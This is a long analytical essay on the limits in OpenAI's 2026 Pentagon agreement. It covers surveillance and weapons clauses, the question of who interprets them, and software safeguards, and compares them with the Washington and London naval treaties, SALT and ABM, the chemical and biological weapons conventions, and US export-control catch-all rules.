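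OpenAI announced additional terms three days after the deal. By then, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users were boycotting OpenAI's products. Under the new terms, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

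Under the new wording, the base-security project looks like a breach, because the office deliberately uses bought data to monitor Americans. The wording also omits "mass" and "unconstrained", so it appears to cover deliberate surveillance of a single person. Of the published terms, it comes closest to a free-standing ban on a use.

The agreement's surveillance ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this phrase could either limit the ban or merely reinforce it. She thinks the rest of the agreement favours the limiting reading, under which the ban refers back to laws that the Pentagon interprets. A good argument against that reading is that buying commercial data is mostly lawful, so the agreement's words about commercially acquired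 information would achieve almost nothing if the ban covered only illegal surveillance.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are the other weak point. Suppose an Army analyst uses a purchased dataset to trace a foreign agent's contacts, and the model also produces detailed profiles of several thousand Americans whom the analyst never intended to monitor. Tillipman notes that the parties could disagree about whether the restriction covers such incidental results, and that without a definition of domestic surveillance or a procedure for handling these results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". The amendment thus closes much of the gap for projects aimed at Americans but leaves part of it open for other projects.

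OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon affirmed its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", will not use the services. Serving them would require a new agreement. This default-deny rule is easy to apply because it depends on who the customer is rather than what they want to do. Unlike the quoted clauses, it also lets OpenAI decide before use begins. However, the rule appears only in OpenAI's description, not in the contract language OpenAI quotes.

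A rule that excludes one customer does not necessarily prevent another from doing the same work. Nolan reports that legal scholars see an increasingly blurred line between military operations and intelligence activities. A combat command could run much the same analysis that the NSA is barred from running, and the published terms do not stop it from sending the results to the NSA.

On 3 March, the day after OpenAI's announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited Axios sources who said the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects the three red lines, but did not mention the amended wording.

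### The law at the time of signing

OpenAI says later changes in law or policy can't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". If that is right, the references work like a fixed list of prohibitions.

The published text clearly supports this claim only for the directive with a date attached. "All lawful purposes" and "Department policy" have no date. Courts reading a statute would let such general references follow later changes in the law, but OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said they were meant to refer to the law at signing. Astral Codex Ten calls that reading highly non-standard. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. The unpublished parts of the contract could settle the matter, but when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language in March,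 OpenAI sent links to Altman's earlier public statements.

The government soon tested the claim when President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before then. Democratic Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

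If a revised directive dropped the second senior review, the Pentagon would, on OpenAI's reading, have to keep the old procedure for weapons that use OpenAI's models while using the new one for everything else. On the other reading, the weapons sentence would loosen as soon as the revision took effect, and only the testing duty would stay tied to the 2023 text. The second outcome seems more likely in practice, because officers will follow the directive in force unless someone tells them about the contract.

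References to law can also make a contract stricter when the law changes. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described draft legislation on autonomous weapons and military AI, whose passage it reported as uncertain. If Congress required human control over some class of weapon, the contract would bar OpenAI's model from directing those weapons independently, even if the contract itself were not amended.

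### Who interprets the terms, and when

Tillipman argues that the two companies' approaches differ mainly in who has the authority to interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. OpenAI accepted similar limits defined by laws and policies that the government interprets. When an officer wants to use the model, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". OpenAI and the government may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but that agreement would end if the government changed its view.

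OpenAI could dispute that view later, but the remedy might come too late to matter. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a supplier that disagrees with the government must usually keep performing the contract while it brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. If it wins, it usually gets money, months or years later. That remedy suits a dispute over an unpaid invoice much better than one over a target the model has already helped select.

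The procedure changes if the deal is an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement outside those rules. OpenAI did not say which type it had signed. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's July 2025 prototype agreement as an other transaction, and documents obtained by The Intercept suggest that OpenAI's classified deployment grew out of its own prototype agreement, so OpenAI's deal may well be one too. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover such agreements, so OpenAI would have only the rights it had negotiated. Those might allow it to suspend service during a dispute, or there might be no dispute procedure at all. If another company's platform delivers the model, some relevant terms may be in a separate contract with that company.

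OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman objects that termination withdraws the whole technology, comes after the misuse, and may not be available for military systems. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until a replacement was available.

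NSPM-11 has since made termination harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that it bars companies from disabling deployed models. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the requirement as a contract term that prevents suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems "without federal approval". If the Pentagon adds the term to OpenAI's contract, OpenAI may need the government's approval to cut off its access.

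### Limits enforced by software

OpenAI responds to these objections that it doesn't rely on contract language alone. It says it will run the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around the models, including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines.

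If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has much more control over its deployed models than Anthropic had. Software can block a request immediately, whereas a contract dispute begins after the model has been used. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available.

The restriction to the cloud protects less than OpenAI suggests. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in a data centre can steer a weapon remotely, just as a human pilot can. The restriction excludes weapons that must work without a connection, but the radar-hunting drones could receive their orders over one. The role of OpenAI's staff is also uncertain. The 27 February contract document that The Intercept obtained provides for company engineers to help government employees use the system, including in "warfighting support settings". These engineers may notice misuse, but nothing published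 gives them the power to stop it.

The published terms also don't settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's control over its safeguards would prevail, or the permission for "all lawful purposes". In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

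Altman seemed to treat the answer as a matter of bargaining power. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If OpenAI's safeguards depend on the quality of its models, those safeguards become less secure whenever a rival catches up.

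### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A document released in 2026 suggests that the Pentagon did want fewer technical limits. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract labelled "P00003". OpenAI's deliverables included "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

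OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the department had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had requested only final, executed documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Some days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version". The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no definite date. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text.

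The evidence indicates that the Pentagon asked for such models, and OpenAI accepts this in its own account. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist, told The Intercept that it probably meant few or no safeguards, but a customer could also use it to ask for a model that no longer refuses harmless military work by mistake. A contract could distinguish the two meanings by setting a target for mistaken refusals and listing the requests the model must still refuse.

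### OpenAI's later principles

The *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which OpenAI issued after the deal, are clearer about surveillance than the contract. OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, a phrase that still depends partly on what the law authorises. It also opposes using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, or to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. It doesn't make these last two limits depend on a statute. The base-security office would violate them if it used its ranking to keep likely protesters out of jobs, even though it had bought the data legally. The principles protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, while the amended contract protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", which would normally exclude a foreign student on a temporary visa.

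OpenAI's principles are looser on weapons than its February red line, which ruled out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The principles require "appropriate human judgment", which does not mean a human decision on every action. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the other constraints on the system. The drones could meet that test, since a commander sets all of these before launch. Yet OpenAI's spokesperson repeated the red line to The Intercept in September. The two positions are compatible only if the Pentagon contract is stricter than the general principles, but the contract's published sentence on weapons is not stricter.

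The principles state what OpenAI will support but do not themselves bind the Pentagon, so OpenAI has to apply them through contracts and safeguards. In February, OpenAI said its deployment would let it verify compliance independently. The principles also allow for work in highly sensitive environments "where our visibility may appropriately be limited", and they call for government officials with the right authority and access to oversee high-risk uses.

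## Weapons treaties that list arms and treaties that ban by purpose

Governments have been writing rules about unlisted weapons for about a century and have tried both defaults. Some treaties limit particular arms by type, size or number and leave states free to build everything else, as the *Lotus* principle suggests. Others ban a whole field of weapons by purpose and list the purposes that remain legal. States have strong reasons to test the wording, and usually no court can stop them, so these treaties are a good record of what happens to cases the text doesn't list.

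### The Washington Treaty and the 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battle fleets they could hardly afford. In February 1922, in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to limit such fleets. The treaty used different defaults for different ships, as the Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) shows.

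The treaty was default-deny for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It named the ships each navy could keep: 18 for the United States, 22 for the British Empire, and 10 each for Japan, France and Italy. Apart from a few agreed exceptions, the three largest navies had to dispose of the rest, and they could build new capital ships only as scheduled replacements. A replacement could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

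For warships of 10,000 tons or less, the treaty was default-permit. Their guns could not exceed 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. Any new warship that exceeded either limit, except an aircraft carrier, counted as a capital ship, whatever its navy called it. A 10,500-ton cruiser would therefore legally have been a capital ship, and the treaty barred navies from starting new capital ships for ten years, with few exceptions.

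To prevent evasion, the treaty barred the parties from building oversized warships for other countries, selling warships to foreign navies, or preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. But none of these clauses affected the number of cruisers. When the parties exchanged ratifications in 1923, France applied the *expressio unius* canon in advance by putting on record that the ratios between the navies could not extend to types of ship that the treaty did not expressly cover.

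Navies then built cruisers up to the treaty's limits. *Treaty Cruisers*, a 1931 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, complained that the conference had created "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without". Before the treaty, navies had been turning to light cruisers with 6-inch guns and to enormous battlecruisers. By 1931 the world had seven battlecruisers and about ten times as many treaty cruisers. The article saw little use for treaty cruisers because they were too weak to survive near a line of battleships, slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to chase, and no better than those ships at scouting. It concluded that the US Navy wanted them because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and because other navies had them.

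### A carrier too small to count

The Washington Treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage, but it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. A smaller ship used only to carry aircraft was not legally a carrier, so its tonnage did not count toward the limit.

Japan started building such a ship, the *Ryujo*, in November 1929. The navy planned a displacement of about 8,000 tons, with a light hull, almost no armour and a single hangar. During construction it doubled the number of aircraft to 48, which meant putting a second hangar on top of the first. The finished ship was top-heavy, and the navy sent it back to be rebuilt about a year after it entered service in 1933.

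By then the *Ryujo* had also lost its legal advantage. The London Treaty of April 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) redefined an aircraft carrier as a ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". This brought the *Ryujo* under the limit before its launch, although Japan had accepted a cramped design to avoid it.

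The London Treaty also capped the total tonnage of the smaller types of warship, which the Washington Treaty had not done. France and Italy did not join that part, so the caps bound only three navies. The figures in the table are in tons, in the order United States, British Empire or Commonwealth, Japan.

| Type of ship | Washington Treaty, 1922 | London Treaty, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000; 525,000; 315,000 | No replacements begun before 1937 |
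| Carriers above 10,000 tons | 135,000; 135,000; 81,000 | Same totals |
| Carriers of 10,000 tons or less | Not counted | Counted in the carrier totals |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | No total | 180,000; 146,800; 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | No total | 143,500; 192,200; 100,450 |
| Destroyers | No total | 150,000; 150,000; 105,500 |
| Submarines | No total | 52,700 each |
| Surface warships of 600 tons or less | No total | Exempt |

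The new categories needed interpreting within seven weeks of signing. The United States asked Japan and Britain to confirm that "category", in the article on replacing old ships, also covered the two sub-categories of cruiser. Otherwise a navy might have claimed the right to replace worn-out light cruisers with heavy ones. Both governments agreed in writing.

The new limits also produced new designs. Japan's *Mogami* class carried fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches and so counted as light cruisers. After the treaty lapsed, Japan replaced those guns with 8-inch ones. The treaty also let each navy fit flight decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. In 1931 the U.S. Naval Institute article described an American proposal for such a hybrid, which the US Navy never built, and called it, in theory, the best all-round cruiser anyone had thought of.

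### The *Tomozuru*

The London Treaty exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less. It exempted those between 600 and 2,000 tons only if they had no torpedoes, no guns beyond certain limits, and a design speed of no more than 20 knots. The negotiators evidently knew what made a small ship dangerous, but presumably did not expect the smallest ships to carry much weaponry.

According to Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, the Japanese navy cancelled its design for a 1,000-ton destroyer because it had too little tonnage left under the treaty, and ordered torpedo boats of less than 600 tons instead. Each was to have three 12.7-centimetre guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. Either the torpedoes or the speed alone would have disqualified the boats from the treaty's exemption for larger vessels.

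The first boat, the *Chidori*, was 30 tons heavier than planned, with a centre of gravity 30 centimetres higher. On trials it rolled more than 30 degrees during a turn, and the navy stopped the test. Shipbuilders added bulges to the sides of the hull, and the boat then passed. A sister ship, the *Tomozuru*, was completed on 24 February 1934 and capsized in rough seas on 12 March while returning from a night exercise, killing 100 men.

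The navy then reviewed the stability of its whole fleet, rebuilt many ships and redesigned those under construction. Kobayashi blames the people who demanded such heavy weapons and the shipbuilders who gave in to them. They do seem responsible, since the exemption didn't require anyone to put a destroyer's weapons on a much smaller hull. But the 600-ton threshold explains why the navy didn't build a bigger hull.

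### Exploited gaps, deliberate gaps and violations

The *Ryujo* and the *Tomozuru* are examples of an *exploited gap*. With each ship, Japan followed the wording of a treaty while working against its purpose. In both cases the negotiators seem to have set the threshold for convenience, without expecting anyone to build a serious warship below it.

The missing limit on cruiser numbers was a *deliberate gap*, which the negotiators left because they could not have agreed otherwise. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the Washington conference by suggesting that the navies limit smaller ships in similar proportions to battleships. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) recounts that Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, objected that Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade and colonies, however many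 other navies had. Limits on smaller ships also appealed less to treasuries and the public than limits on battleships did, and most navies had surplus small ships from the war. If the delegates had pressed the point, they might have lost their agreement on battleships.

In a *violation*, by contrast, a party breaks a rule that covers the case. Japan declared that its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes of heavy cruiser displaced 10,000 tons, the Washington Treaty limit. Hall writes that they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

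These failures need different remedies. A better definition can close an exploited gap, as the London Treaty did for small carriers in one article. Redrafting alone cannot close a deliberate gap, because the parties still have to resolve the disagreement that produced it. The naval powers failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927, and three of them succeeded only in 1930. Clearer wording does little against a violation unless someone can detect the breach and respond.

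States can also exploit a gap that a treaty's drafters left deliberately. The delegates in Washington left cruiser numbers open because nobody was competing in cruisers, but the limits they set on each ship then gave navies something to compete over. The treaty did require a conference about eight years after it took effect to consider changes in response to "possible technical and scientific developments".

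### Whether the treaties caused the building

Navies appear to have shifted their effort from listed ships to unlisted ones, though historians disagree about how much of that shift the treaties caused. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that limits on one weapon move competition to others. He cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who held that the Washington conference ensured that cruisers would become substantially larger and more heavily armed, and Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships.

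But Costlow, a former Pentagon official, also argues that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, said he saw no chance of building the eight battleships and eight battlecruisers Japan had planned, and wanted an opportunity to scrap the plan. Britain had been cutting its naval budget since 1919 on the assumption it would fight no great war for ten years. If governments would have given up many battleships anyway, their navies might have turned to cruisers without a treaty.

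Ships similar to the heavy cruiser also existed or were being designed before the treaty was signed in 1922. Britain had the *Hawkins* class, with 7.5-inch guns and a displacement slightly below 10,000 tons, and Japan had been designing cruisers with 8-inch guns. The treaty may therefore have standardized a type of ship that some navies would have built anyway, in smaller numbers. Hall, however, says that the Washington limits almost exclusively determined the design of later heavy cruisers.

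Hall's evidence on numbers points the other way. For the first four years of the London Treaty, Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines near their earlier levels, well below what the treaty allowed, because they were short of money and expected further cuts at the next conference. In 1930 only Japan was at or near the limit in each of these classes, so a ceiling evidently doesn't always become a target. Hall also credits the treaty with preventing a cruiser race between Britain and the United States that was about to start in 1929.

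The treaties' influence is clearest in the design of individual ships. Without the treaties, it is hard to explain why so many cruisers were built at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, or why any navy would put a destroyer's weapons on a 600-ton hull. The evidence that treaties made governments buy more ships in total is much weaker.

### SALT I and the warheads it did not count

In May 1972, fifty years after the Washington Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with two agreements. In one of them, the Interim Agreement, they chose to count launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines, and froze the number for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. A protocol capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union,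 and each side could reach its cap only by retiring older launchers.

The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and it expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. By 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). By the mid-1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with three warheads, for a total of 1,650. It also fitted 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried between four and ten warheads.

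The number of American missile launchers stayed at 1,710 for all five years, but the limit on launchers did not stop growth in the number of warheads, which mattered most to anyone under attack. Estimates vary with the counting method, but commonly cited figures put American strategic warheads, including weapons on bombers, at about 5,700 in 1972 and 8,500 in 1977. The Soviet figure rose from about 2,500 to about 4,000.

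The gap was deliberate. In 1970 the United States had proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them but not on testing them, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Launchers were also much easier to verify than warheads, because satellites could photograph a silo but their images couldn't show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

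American engineers had developed MIRVs in the 1960s, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence, so the limit on launchers did not cause them. But it made them more attractive, because extra warheads did not count against it. Jared Kaplan similarly objects that if AI models were limited by perplexity, developers would improve whatever the measure leaves out.

The SALT I Interim Agreement also barred both sides from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet Union would not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation issued its own definition, based on a missile's volume. The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, a much larger missile than the one it replaced, in silos for light missiles. American critics called this cheating, but the American definition did not bind the Soviet Union, and both governments had known when they signed that the word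 was undefined.

Later treaties limited warheads more directly. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never approved by the US Senate, would have limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type of missile. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. Counting rules still left gaps. New START, the 2010 successor, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead even though it could carry many.

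### A default-deny treaty and weapons nobody had built

The other SALT I agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, worked the opposite way. It banned both sides from deploying any system to shoot down long-range missiles, except for the few sites and interceptors it described. It also banned developing and testing such systems at sea, in the air or in space.

The ABM Treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles. In an agreed statement, they said that the two sides would discuss specific limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if such systems appeared.

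In 1985, while the United States was researching space lasers, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of these texts. Its lawyers argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the technology of 1972, so the ban on development and testing did not cover space lasers and the agreed statement required only talks before deployment. Critics, including Senator Sam Nunn, replied that the phrase only gave the components of 1972 as examples, so the ban already covered lasers.

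The critics had the better argument, since a treaty that banned space-based defences but allowed the most likely kind would have achieved little. The administration said it would follow the narrower reading for the time being but insisted that the broader one was legally correct. The Clinton administration later returned to the narrower reading, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. Even a default-deny rule with a clause about future technology can become default-permit if its scope depends on a list that one party reads as closed.

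### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids this problem by defining chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list of chemicals. It covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers and diplomats call this approach the *general purpose criterion*.

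A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin. The Convention then lists four groups of permitted purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and "other peaceful purposes";
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel;
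- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

For toxic chemicals, the Convention is therefore default-deny. A government that holds one must be able to name a permitted purpose that fits the type and amount. A waterworks may hold many tonnes of chlorine to disinfect water, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells has made chemical weapons. A government could not justify holding several tonnes of nerve agent by saying it tests gas masks, because a few grams may be enough for that.

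The Convention does have lists, called schedules, but they name chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures" rather than define what is banned. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. The Convention restricts these most tightly, limiting each country to one tonne in total. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Countries must declare specified activities involving scheduled chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of the sites. Inspectors could not check every factory that handles something poisonous, so the schedules focus their work on the greatest risks.

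Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because so many industries use it. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon, including at Douma in 2018. Under a treaty that banned only listed chemicals, Syria could have argued that this use was lawful.

The general purpose criterion has its own weakness, because purposes are hard to see. Hall notes that a warship is easy to measure and compare and hard to hide. An inspector can find a drum of chemicals and still not know its intended use. The condition about types and quantities helps because it ties intention to checkable facts. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no government had requested one by the Convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, partly because an inspection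 that found nothing could embarrass the accuser.

### Novichok before and after the schedules

The Novichok nerve agents are the clearest test of the general purpose criterion. Soviet chemists developed them in secret during the Cold War, and negotiators left them out of the schedules. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after exposure to the same agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

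The Convention already banned making the nerve agent for the attack, even though the schedules did not list it, because a nerve agent is a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. Verification did have a gap, because no routine declaration specifically covered agents of this kind.

In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first such change since the treaty took effect, and the additions applied from June 2020. That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled some of the newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. The general purpose criterion already covered this agent. A ban limited to the schedules would have needed another amendment to cover it, only weeks after the last one took effect.

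### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre

Because the Convention bans toxic chemicals for all but a few purposes, a government that wants to use one has an incentive to fit the use into a permitted purpose. Law enforcement is the most contested of these purposes. The negotiators did not define it, and the phrase "including domestic riot control purposes" implies that it covers more than riot control.

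In October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building to make everyone unconscious, then stormed it and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. British government scientists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

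Russia could argue that ending a hostage crisis at home was law enforcement. The Convention's ban on using riot control agents as a method of warfare did not apply. One objection was that these drugs were not riot control agents, whose effects must disappear soon after exposure ends. Another was that a dose strong enough to disable an armed militant will kill some people in a crowd of mixed age and health, so the "type" of chemical did not fit the purpose. Defenders of a wider reading answered that the text allows law enforcement in general, and that governments use toxic drugs for other legal purposes, such as executions.

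In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights considered the siege under the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that the decision to use the gas did not breach the hostages' right to life, but that Russia had planned the rescue and medical care inadequately. The ruling did not settle the meaning of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A state that develops a knockout aerosol for its police also acquires chemicals, equipment and experience that its army could use. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but a state may not have to declare a drug it holds for other police uses if the drug is not on the treaty's schedules. It could therefore build a stockpile for a permitted purpose without other countries knowing.

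In December 2021 the Convention's members voted, over Russia's opposition, to adopt an understanding that law enforcement does not include the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. This narrowed the permitted purpose without amending the treaty. The decision lists only one means of delivery and one class of drug, so it does not settle whether, for example, police may fire the same drug in a dart. It also has less force than an amendment, and a government that voted against it may claim that it changes nothing.

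The line between police work and war can also be hard to maintain in practice. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected from a trench on the front line. Police may use CS on rioters, but the Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. Telling these uses apart did not require a new schedule, but the OPCW's report did not say who had used the gas.

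### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 used a similar test twenty years earlier. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no schedules and no exception for law enforcement. It took effect in 1975, but it covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it applies to a harmful toxin that someone designs with AI in 2026.

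But the Convention does not create an inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries that keep the official text, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran much of the work under cover of legitimate research on drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in 1992.

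This was a plain violation. Soviet officials made weapons that the treaty banned and lied about them, rather than exploiting an agent it had overlooked or a loose reading of peaceful purposes. No drafting could have prevented the violation, although inspections might have made it riskier. Negotiators tried to add a system of declarations and visits in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

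Disputes about the permitted purposes are harder to classify. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to learn how dangerous it was. Officials called this defensive, but critics pointed out that the peaceful-purpose exception applies to agents and toxins, while a separate clause bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The answer then largely depends on whether a copy built for study counts as designed for hostile use. A similar question arises when an AI company lets approved testers exploit software flaws, since the same work can serve defence or attack.

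The Biological Weapons Convention gives no neutral body the power to decide such cases. Members can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia did both, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing banned work, which the United States and Ukraine denied. The consultation ended without consensus. Russia then asked the Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it, and the proposal failed.

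## Export licensing and its catch-all clauses

Treaty members can take years to change a definition, as the naval powers did with small aircraft carriers, but an export-control agency writes the rules and issues the licences, so it can take only days to change what a company may ship. In the United States that agency is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its Export Administration Regulations control a listed set of goods and leave most others alone, but several catch-all clauses can require a licence for something not on the list.

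### Four questions for an exporter

The regulations apply to almost everything in the United States, to American goods abroad, and to some foreign goods that depend on American technology. Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules. For anything else the regulations cover, the exporter has to answer four questions. The exporter might, for example, be an Ohio company that sells freeze-dryers. Laboratories use freeze-dryers to preserve vaccines, but a weapons programme could use them to turn anthrax into a storable powder.

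1. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? The list describes goods, software and technology in technical terms. It includes sterilisable freeze-dryers that can condense at least 10 kilograms of ice a day.
2. Does the destination need a licence? Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. The company can send a large freeze-dryer to Germany without a licence, but not to Vietnam.
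3. Does an exception apply? Some temporary exports, replacement parts and sales to friendly governments can go without a licence, though few exceptions are open to equipment that could help make biological weapons.
4. Does an end-use or end-user rule catch the item anyway? The company needs a licence for even the smallest freeze-dryer if it knows that the buyer will use it for biological weapons. It also needs one for most sales to organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk.

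Goods that are in scope but not on the Commerce Control List are classified as *EAR99*. Most consumer goods are EAR99, and so is a freeze-dryer that condenses 5 kilograms a day. They usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or the fourth question applies to them. This residual category has its own code, and an exporter who writes that code on its paperwork has at least had to compare the item with the list.

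Western governments adopted catch-all clauses in the early 1990s, after Iraq had equipped its weapons programmes partly with ordinary industrial goods that no list covered. The clauses restrict sales according to their purpose, as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals, but an official can still approve a sale. Whether they apply depends heavily on what the exporter knows. BIS counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. It also publishes warning signs, such as a buyer who offers cash for expensive equipment or doesn't understand what it does, and a company that ignores them can't later plead ignorance.

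### Letters to a single exporter

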